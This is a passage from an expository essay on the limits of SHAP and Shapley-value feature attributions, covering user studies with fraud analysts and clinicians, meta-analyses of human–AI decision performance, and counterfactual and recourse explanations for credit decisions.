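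Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had caused the change in sentiment. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the attribution scores identified the affected features fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52.

These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look. The scores explained the classifiers, while the measured effects were those of the language model, and the two may use the features differently. The measure of sentiment was also imperfect, since it moved in the expected direction for only 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. These problems don't affect the finding that SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than any of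 them agreed with the measured effects. Analysts who run several attribution methods and are reassured when the results match may only be learning that the methods are mathematically similar.

### From one model to the next

So far the inferences have concerned a single model. Scientists often go further and treat a ranking of features as a finding about their subject, which assumes that another equally good model would give roughly the same ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that this assumption can't hold in general when features are collinear, meaning that each is close to a linear function of others. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, and has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

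The earlier example of a feature B and its copy C shows the conflict. One training run may produce a model that relies on B, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies on C, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs. A ranking that stays the same can be faithful to both models only if it does not rank B and C against each other.

This limit comes from the data, so it remains however well the attribution method describes each model. A scientist can at least detect it by retraining the model several times and checking which parts of the ranking stay the same. The limit that Bilodeau and colleagues found comes instead from the properties of the method and holds even for a single feature.

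## How people read the scores and whether the scores help them

The proofs in the previous section concern an ideal reader who knows what a Shapley value measures and draws the best inference the numbers allow. Real readers bring their own questions to a chart of scores, and they judge it partly by whether it matches what they already believe. The scores might still help them, for instance by helping them notice a fact they had missed. To find out, researchers have to give people a task and compare their results with and without the scores.

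### Why this output rather than the average

The scores for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the baseline, so Kumar and colleagues interpret them as explaining why the model's output was f(x) rather than its average, E(f(x)). For the loan applicant who scored 85, the scores explain why she did not score the average of 50.

People seldom ask how a prediction compares with the average score. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to one another and found that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q, an outcome they had expected or hoped for. Miller calls Q the foil. A rejected applicant's foil is approval, which may be far from the average score. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller, Piers Howe and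 Liz Sonenberg add the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because one only has to find what differs between the two cases.

The average can be an odd point of comparison, since it may be an outcome that nobody could get. In the moving company example, a man's scores explain why he got 1 rather than the average of 0.9, but every applicant gets either 1 or 0. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average may not be what anyone who understands the situation would expect.

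Miller's second finding is that explanations are selective. People rarely want the complete cause of an event, and they choose a few causes to explain it. A Shapley value instead averages all of a feature's marginal contributions, each of which is a contrast between knowing the feature and not knowing it. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this average is a sensible summary, because some contrasts mean much more to the reader than others. Software can shorten the chart by showing only the features with the largest scores, but it still selects them by their average over all contrasts, not by their relevance to the reader's question.

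### The beetle with long wings

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an example that Miller took from Lipton. Beetles of a certain species grow longer wings if they live at certain temperatures and have at least one of two mutations. Lipton argues that when people ask why one beetle has long wings and another does not, they prefer the temperature as the explanation because it was necessary. Neither mutation was necessary, since the other would have had the same effect, and people prefer the temperature even if they know which mutation was responsible. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit between the temperature and the mutations.

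They do not calculate the scores, but the calculation is simple. Let a group of facts be worth 1 if it is enough to produce long wings and 0 if it is not. In a beetle with both mutations, the temperature completes the explanation in four of the six orders in which the facts can be added, and each mutation does so in one. The temperature therefore scores 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, the same proportions as the 4, 1 and 1 that features A, B and the copy C received earlier. In a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation score 1/2 each. The temperature thus scores higher than a mutation in the first beetle but not in the second, though on Lipton's account people would give the same explanation for both.

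The preference for temperature depends on the other beetle, so the example is less decisive than it looks. If the other beetle has the same mutation but lived in the cold, temperature is the only difference. If it lived at the same temperature but has no mutation, the mutation is the obvious explanation, and giving each feature a score of 1/2 is wrong for both comparisons.

### Letting the user choose the comparison

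One remedy is to follow the advice of Merrick and Taly, mentioned earlier, and let the person who wants the explanation choose the comparison. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Formulate a contrastive question and pick the reference inputs that fit it. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, one would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, and not with all essays.
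2. Approximate the Shapley values against each reference separately, replacing absent features with the values from that one reference.
3. Explain the result by summarising these sets of scores, after checking that an average would not hide important differences between them.

This works well for the beetle. If the reference is a beetle that had the same mutation but lived in the cold, temperature gets the full score of 1. If the reference is a beetle that lived at the same temperature but had no mutations, the mutation gets the score of 1.

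Merrick and Taly prove that ordinary interventional scores are the average of these single-reference scores over the whole population. Kernel SHAP therefore averages many comparisons, which can cancel out. When a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, the temperature scored 47 and the hour of the day only 3. But when Merrick and Taly looked at the references one by one, the hour had the largest score in over 60% of the comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others.

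The average also depends on which references the software draws. With 100 random references, the hour scored −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. The official Kernel SHAP software showed a warning if the user supplied more than 100 references.

Merrick and Taly use a loan example to show how deliberately choosing the comparison group can change an explanation. A LendingClub applicant with a high income had a predicted default risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval. They explained this prediction first by comparing the applicant with all applicants, then with only the accepted ones.

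| Compared with | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the applicant's debt ratio, credit score and income had nothing to do with the rejection. All three were typical of applicants overall, many of whom the lender also rejected, but worse than those of accepted applicants.

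This reply deals with the complaint that nobody asks about the average. It does less for selectivity, since the method still divides the difference among all the features that distinguish the applicant from the references. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) almost takes for granted that people who ask for an explanation have a contrasting outcome in mind. It also distinguishes between explaining the model and explaining the real-world process behind the data. The user has to choose between these, since they call for different reference distributions. Merrick and Taly start from the user's question, which brings them close to Kumar and colleagues, who want explanations to start from a specific use.

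### What readers do with the charts

Miller also found that explanations are social, in that people adapt them to what they think the listener believes. A SHAP chart is the same for every reader, so readers have to interpret it themselves.

Kumar and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how people read Shapley scores. In one, from 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists as they used interpretability tools, including the SHAP package. Many did not understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. The participants built models for a living, so a lack of technical training can't explain the problem.

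The other study is Samir Passi and Steven Jackson's fieldwork with a corporate data science team, published in 2018. At one meeting, the developers showed project managers a list of the features that mattered most to a model, and the managers concluded from the list that the model was useful. Some highly ranked features matched the managers' business intuitions, which everyone took as a good sign. Others were counterintuitive, and a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex math" to reveal things people may not know or fully understand. The list could hardly have counted against the model, because the managers took agreement with their intuitions as confirmation and the data scientist explained disagreement away. The episode concerned importance lists in general, but people could read a SHAP chart the same way.

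*Prescribing a dose of transparency* found something similar in interviews with doctors and other heart specialists. The participants strongly supported SHAP charts, and many liked them because the rankings agreed with their clinical experience. One clinician was pleased to see a blood marker of heart strain at the top because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Most found the charts intuitive after a brief explanation, but people can find a chart intuitive and still misread it. A familiar feature at the top is also weak evidence that the model uses it sensibly, since conditional scores can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

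Researchers often measure whether people look at explanations or like them, but not whether they understand them. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a study of software that draws up nurses' shifts, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the SHAP explanations. Nurses who used them more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study did not test whether anyone interpreted the rankings correctly. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI that reads medical images at the bedside or in local clinics. Only two showed explanations to the clinical users, and none checked whether users understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

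Understanding a model may not be enough to use it well either. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which some participants saw a simple, transparent model with few features. They were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

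### Telling true alerts from false ones

People hope to use SHAP mainly for a few things, and one of them is noticing a model's mistakes. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested this in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* with 159 participants, most of them students. In the study, an alert is a positive prediction, such as "this transaction is fraudulent", that a person has to confirm or dismiss.

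In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether alerts from a model were correct. The model used five features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students first judged ten alerts from the person's details and the model's confidence, then saw the same alerts with a SHAP chart and could change their answers. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it.

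The difference was not significant, but that could simply mean that Weerts and colleagues had too little data. They therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. The test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more in either direction. In a separate round, the students rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale, and the ratings were also practically the same in both conditions. One weakness is that the students committed to an answer before they saw the chart, so some may have stuck with it out of habit.

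The second experiment avoided this problem. Another 57 participants, mostly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP, judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics, using 13 features. Each participant saw one set of alerts with SHAP and a different set without it. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or effort, though the estimate for accuracy was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

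The SHAP charts changed what the participants thought about without making their answers noticeably better. For one pupil, 2 of 20 written answers mentioned the number of absences without a chart, compared with 11 of 29 when the chart gave absences a large score. A similar shift occurred for five of the fourteen pupils. In their reflections on the first experiment, students wrote that they took a plausible explanation as a sign that the prediction was correct and mentally adjusted the model's confidence when the explanation seemed odd.

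Both experiments used students and simplified tasks. An expert with a hundred features to look through might benefit more from a chart that points to six of them.

### The first trial with fraud analysts

An application-grounded study removes these simplifications by having the real users do the real task with real data. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran one at the fraud-detection company Feedzai with three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model scored each payment's risk of fraud, and the analysts decided whether to accept or decline the payments with inconclusive scores.

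In the first stage of the trial, the analysts saw only the details of the transaction. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation of that score. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation showed the six features with the largest scores, in red if they made fraud seem more likely and in green if less likely. Half of the transactions were fraudulent.

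| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

In this trial, none of the explanations made analysts significantly more accurate than they were with the score alone, and they were most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation. The score alone made them faster but left their accuracy barely above chance. People sometimes cite the trial as evidence that explanations help, since analysts were almost nine percentage points more accurate with SHAP than with the score alone and took about one extra second per transaction. At best, the explanations recovered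 part of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score.

The analysts also saw quite different explanations depending on the method. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their top six features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used a small set of features, the most common of which appeared in about 90% of its explanations. The analysts were less inclined to agree that LIME's explanations had helped them decide faster.

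### The second trial, closer to the real job

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the trial with the same analysts, retailer and three explanation methods. They changed several features of the design because they thought the first trial had differed too much from the analysts' actual job to show whether explanations would help them do it.

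They restored the true fraud rate of 15% among reviewed transactions. They also let the analysts escalate doubtful transactions to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and increased the sample to 500 transactions for each type of information. To test whether the content of an explanation matters, they used two placebos. One showed features picked at random, and the other showed features unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the card number.

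The most important change was to measure money instead of accuracy. "Percent dollar regret" is the share of the possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

regret = (losses from blocked legitimate sales + losses from missed frauds) / (revenue from all legitimate sales)

These amounts include long-term effects, which Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated from past data and conversations with the analysts. By their estimate, a legitimate $100 sale is worth $400 because a satisfied customer comes back. Blocking it costs only $80 on average, since many customers pay another way or return later. Missing a $100 fraud costs $300. They assumed that every escalated transaction was decided correctly, but added ten minutes to its decision time.

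| Information shown | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random explanations | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 1.2% |
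| Data, score and irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 1.6% |

None of the differences in regret was significant, even when Amarasinghe and colleagues varied their estimates of the costs. The score saved the analysts about 28 seconds per transaction. About 22 of those seconds came from the drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, at ten minutes per escalation. Adding TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower without making them more accurate or reducing regret.

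The random explanations, used as placebos, did about as well as the real ones. Without the ten-minute penalties, TreeSHAP and the random explanations each added roughly ten seconds to the time the analysts took with the score alone. This is consistent with the analysts reading the explanation and then making the decision they would have made without it.

The results also show that accuracy can be misleading. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the highest regret, because they approved more transactions and so missed more fraud, which is the more expensive error. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than analysts in any row of the table. If frauds and legitimate sales had the same average value, that analyst's regret would have been about 13%, also higher than any in the table.

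### More confidence but no better decisions

The analysts rated their confidence after each decision. They were sure of 24% of their decisions when they had the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for LIME and TreeInterpreter were significant. All three methods also led the analysts to rate the available information more highly. If the analysts had really become more certain, one would expect them to escalate fewer transactions, but they did not. Regret was also highest with the explanations that gave them the most confidence.

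The analysts noticed when an explanation was poor. With random or irrelevant features, their confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than the raw data alone, although they still had all of that data and the score. Their decisions, however, were no worse. If a developer had asked these analysts which explanations were good, their answers would have been sensible but would not have predicted which explanations improved their work.

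In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that explanations could point to data worth a closer look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and a third carefully checked each one against the data. The analysts suggested showing how often similar explanations had been right in the past, and how the highlighted features compared with their team's usual reasons for a decision. The explanations had given them one more thing to read, and they wanted the interface to put the important data in one place instead.

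### How much the fraud trials can show

Both trials used the same three analysts. They were the only such analysts at the company, so the second trial could not have recruited more, but three people cannot represent the profession. They also saw the types of information in a fixed order: the data alone, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Some of the time saved with the score may therefore have come from practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with the random explanations partly because they had learned to ignore explanations by the end.

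Practice could also explain part of the rise in confidence from stage to stage, but it does not easily explain why confidence fell again with the placebos, which came last.

The finding on regret is less precise than the size of the trial suggests. At a fraud rate of 15%, the 500 transactions in each row of the table include only about 75 frauds, so a few expensive ones could noticeably change the result. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence of a benefit, but unlike Weerts and colleagues, they did not test whether they could rule out a benefit large enough to be useful. The analysts also had little time with each type of explanation and received no feedback on their decisions. They do receive feedback at work, and it might teach them when to trust an explanation.

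The score itself made the analysts less accurate in the first trial and more accurate in the second. The fraud rate may partly explain the difference. The analysts were used to approving most transactions, a habit that was bound to produce many errors in the first trial, where half the transactions were fraudulent. The trials' results on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues imply. They describe the gain in the first trial as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. SHAP did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions in either trial compared with the score alone.

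### Trials with doctors

Some medical trials have found clear improvements. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each predicted whether treatment would control the disease in ten real patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with the help of a model and SHAP explanations. With help, they correctly identified 87% of the patients whose disease came under control, up from 72%, and their overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. Specialists and non-specialists both improved, though the physicians became slightly worse at identifying the patients whose disease was not controlled.

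This is good evidence that the tool as a whole helped the physicians, but it does not show that SHAP did, because they received the model's prediction and its explanation together. The assessment with the tool was also their second of each patient, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. A third group that saw the prediction without the explanation would have separated these effects.

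Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, probably the best-known medical test of SHAP. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either, but the study did not test how they did with the predictions alone.

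The missing comparison, with people who see a prediction but no explanation, matters because a good prediction can help a great deal on its own. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, people who saw an AI's predictions 69%, and the AI alone 73%. A study that compared only unaided people with people who saw explained predictions would have shown a large gain even if the explanations had contributed nothing.

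### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, including that one. It covers 370 separate results from 74 papers, though people sometimes describe it as covering 370 studies. Differences are measured in standard deviations so that tasks with different scales can be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on studying the effect of explanations.

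This conclusion relies on comparing experiments that had explanations with others that did not. These experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which could have hidden a real effect of explanations. The analysis covered all kinds of explanations, not just Shapley values.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a newer analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. They obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. But this time the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory and warn that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Generative AI usually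 gives its explanations in sentences, so the result is weak evidence about charts of feature scores.

Felix Haag's meta-analyses address the question more directly because they compare people given an AI's prediction and an explanation with people given only the prediction. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) combined 16 studies of tasks with two possible answers. Explained predictions improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations over no help but by only 0.09 over the prediction alone, and the second gain was not significant at the usual 5% level. A gain of 0.09 would put the average person with an explanation ahead of about 54% of people given only the prediction.

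| Type of explanation | Gain over the prediction alone (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution or importance | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.39 |
| Similar examples | 0.18 | −0.43 to 0.80 |

Feature attribution, the group that includes SHAP, had the smallest estimated gain, but the three types did not differ significantly. Study quality mattered more: studies with a high risk of bias reported an average gain of 0.38 from explanations, compared with 0.07 for those with a low risk. The small overall advantage may come largely from weaker studies.

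An updated version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between predictions with explanations and predictions alone. It reaches much the same conclusions: explanations add little on average, studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains, and the type of explanation makes no significant difference.

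Explanations can help in some tasks even when their average effect is small. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to estimate how much an explanation could improve a decision. It reanalysed an experiment on deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation tested reliably improved people's decisions. Haag suggests that, to be effective, support may need to be tailored to the user and the case more closely than choosing between types of explanation allows.

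## Explanations for people who want a different decision

Someone who has been refused a bank loan wants to know what she could change to get one, and may not care how the bank's model works in general. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't give her this guidance, and several research groups have built methods that try to. These methods have their own problems, and none of them exactly fits the laws on explaining credit decisions.

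### Why a positive score is not advice

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has a single feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Consider a model with one feature, x, that outputs 2 − (x − 1)². If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0, because (x − 1)² averages 2. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, the highest the model can give. Since x is the only feature, its Shapley value is the whole difference from the average, +2. Raising x to 2 would lower her output to 1, though she might expect it to help, because her x is above its average of 0 and has a positive Shapley value.

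Negative scores are just as hard to act on. A person with x = −1 and a person with x = 3 both get an output and a score of −2, but the first needs to raise x and the second needs to lower it.

Merrick and Taly suggest using an approved applicant as the reference instead of the average. Kumar and colleagues point out that the scores still would not correspond to actions, because an input's score combines several marginal contributions, and the effect of changing that input alone is only one of them.

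Suppose an applicant has a low income and high debt, and the reference is an approved applicant with a high income and low debt. One bank requires both a high income and low debt, while another accepts either. Both banks refuse her, and income and debt each get a Shapley value of −1/2 at both banks. Fixing either problem would get her the loan at the second bank, but the first would still refuse her unless she fixed both.

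### The nearest input with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people about a changed input that would have led to a different output. In their example, a person was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. People usually want to know why they got one decision rather than another, and a statement like this explains that and includes the size of the change.

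The method needs the model, the person's data, a target output y′ and a measure of distance d. It then searches for an input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the person's real data. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points, since it can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. They suggest using the different solutions as alternative explanations.

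The result depends heavily on the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, a test score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. The table shows what the student would have needed for an average prediction.

| Measure of distance | Grade average | Test score |
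|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is impossible on a scale that normally ends at 4. Wachter and colleagues prefer the last because it tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

For two Black students, the preferred version produced counterfactuals in which they had a higher test score and were white. This is useless as advice but good evidence that the model's predictions depend on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of many ways to get a different result.

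### Limits on what a person can change

Changes that nobody can make are the main concern of Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Their method takes a linear model, a person's features x, a set A(x) of the changes open to that person, and a cost for each change. It looks for the cheapest action a that leads to approval:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

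The set A(x) can encode that age is fixed, that a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, or that credit cards come in whole numbers. An integer-programming solver then either finds the easiest action or proves that there is none. In the experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The proof matters because a search like that of Wachter and colleagues may miss a solution that exists, so its failure doesn't show that a person has no recourse.

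The method solves the problem repeatedly, each time excluding the combinations of features it has already used, and produces a list of changes that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. One entry might be reducing an applicant's credit cards from five to three, and another might be reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

A bank can also run the method on all its applicants before it starts using a model. Ustun and colleagues did this with models that predicted credit-card default for 30,000 people. Changing a setting that controls how many features a model uses hardly affected accuracy, but it nearly doubled the median difficulty of getting a different decision and left some people with no way to get one. The main obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. Recording only recent defaults would have made a different decision possible for these people.

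In a second experiment, they trained one model on everyone and another only on people 35 and over. They then measured the largest shift in percentile rank that each person would need in any one feature to get a different decision. The median for young adults was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

The quality of the advice depends on A(x). A flipset for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. This change was feasible, but no lender would want to recommend it. The proof that no action exists applies only to linear models. A linear approximation to a more complex model may help find actions, but it cannot show that there are none.

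### Scoring a feature by whether changing it works

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, keep the familiar format of a ranked list of features but change what the ranking measures. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that would produce the desired decision. The method works with any model that one can query:

1. List the feasible changes to the feature, or draw a random sample of them.
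2. Add any automatic consequences of each change. A longer account history, for instance, also makes the person older.
3. Run the model on every resulting input and record the share that it approves.

In one example, the model refuses an applicant who is 24, has three loans and has no guarantor. It would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one. It would also approve her if she had a guarantor, however many loans she had.

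To compare these scores with Shapley values, we need to know more about the model and the other applicants. Suppose the model approves everyone aged 30 or over and applies the same rule to all younger applicants as to her. A quarter of applicants are under 30, half have a guarantor, and they are equally likely to have zero, one, two or three loans. The three features are independent. The average chance of approval is then 15/16, and the interventional Shapley values divide the difference between that average and her refusal, which counts as 0, among the three features.

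| Feature | Shapley value | Feasible changes | Changes that work | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.44 | None | None | 0 |
| Number of loans | −0.25 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Guarantor | −0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values rank her age first and the other two features equally. This is a reasonable account of how she differs from the average applicant, since most applicants get approved on age alone. The responsiveness scores would lead her to seek a guarantor. A counterfactual explanation might instead suggest repaying exactly one loan, which is useful because she would be refused again if she repaid two.

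The score treats all feasible changes as equally likely, which is a serious weakness for a feature such as income. Cheon and colleagues mention that a lender could set a loose upper limit of a billion for income. Almost every random change would then make the applicant a multimillionaire, so her score could be close to 1 even if she needed a raise she could never get. They offer a version that weights changes by how difficult they are, but somebody has to specify the difficulty of each change.

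They also describe the score as an upper bound, because people may face constraints that the lender doesn't know about. This is true of a score of zero, but other scores can rise when fewer changes are feasible. For example, if the applicant can afford to repay only one loan, her score for loans rises from 0.67 to 1.

### How often lenders' usual reasons would help

American lenders often use SHAP or LIME to pick the reasons they give to people they refuse. Cheon and colleagues tested this practice on three public lending data sets. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the highest scores and checked whether any feasible change to one of them alone would have led to approval. The first percentage column below shows the percentage of refused applicants whom no single change could have helped. The other columns show the percentage who received a list with no useful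 features.

| Data set and model | No single change works | SHAP | LIME | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 59.0% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 74.7% | 82.3% | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 25.8% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 65.1% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 31.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 27.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% |
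| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 24.0% | 43.3% | 41.8% | 30.6% |

Some applicants who could not have gained approval by changing one feature could have done so by changing several together. Between 7% and 53% of refused applicants, depending on the data and model in the table, had no route to approval. SHAP still produced four reasons for each of them. One person's list included average years of credit history and use of revolving credit, although improving these would not have led to approval.

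Some people can't get a different decision by changing any single feature, so it would be unfair to count them against SHAP. Among the rest, SHAP's lists included at least one useful feature for 55% to 75% of people on the HELOC and Give Me Some Credit data, but for almost nobody on the German data. Filtering out features that people can't change, such as age, fixed part of the problem, raising these rates to between 47% and 92%. But few of the filtered lists contained only useful features. None did on the German data, and at most 23% did in any row of the table.

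The responsiveness score method leaves out every feature with a score of zero, so the fact that its lists contained only useful features is not evidence in its favour. Its advantage is that it identifies people whom no single change would help, so the lender knows they need a different kind of explanation.

A list that names a useful feature can still mislead applicants if it doesn't show how far to change it. Cheon and colleagues trained boosted trees on a more detailed version of the Give Me Some Credit data. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. She would be approved if she reduced this to 66%, rejected at 55%, and approved again below about 50%. Another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, would have been approved if they had earned at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists named even one feature that the applicant could change to get approved, that kept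 working past some threshold, and that had to move in the direction most people would expect.

### What the advice takes for granted

The example of the lower income is awkward for Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019). In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, they thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn to favor a lower income or that anyone would allow it to. A lender can prevent this by constraining the model never to treat a higher income as worse. Their other worries apply even with that constraint.

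People can't change features directly. They can only take actions, which may change several features at once. Someone whose bank tells him to earn more might move to a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment. If the model also uses that feature, he could be refused again. Waiting for a raise in his current job would improve both features, so he would need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. An explanation that leaves out length of employment gives him no reason to consider it before changing jobs.

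Another problem is that finding the "nearest" change requires a common scale for unlike features. A year in a job may be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, but neither figure measures which change is easier for a particular applicant. The percentile measure used by Ustun and colleagues has the same limitation, since by default it treats a shift of one percentile as equally hard in every feature. An applicant might also have good reasons to reject the change rated easiest, for example if she needs to change jobs for better health insurance.

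Lenders could tailor their advice by collecting information about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because an explanation meant to give people more control would require them to give up their privacy.

A lender can usually choose among many counterfactuals, which gives it power over the applicant. The changes that would earn a low-interest loan may differ from those that would earn a high-interest one. A lender could describe only the changes that lead to the more profitable loan, and its explanation would still be true. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, and flipsets do this systematically. But disclosing more counterfactuals makes the lender's model easier to reconstruct, so lenders have a reason to disclose few.

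Barocas and colleagues also point out that the most useful advice may leave out the most important reason for a decision. An explanation that lists only what an applicant can change would omit her race and age, even if one of them weighed heavily against her. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to see those features, so for this purpose a Shapley list that puts age first is better than one that leaves it out.

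### Advice that expires

Earning more or building up a credit history takes time, and the bank may have retrained its model by the time the applicant returns. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. That would protect applicants but oblige lenders to honour judgements they no longer believe.

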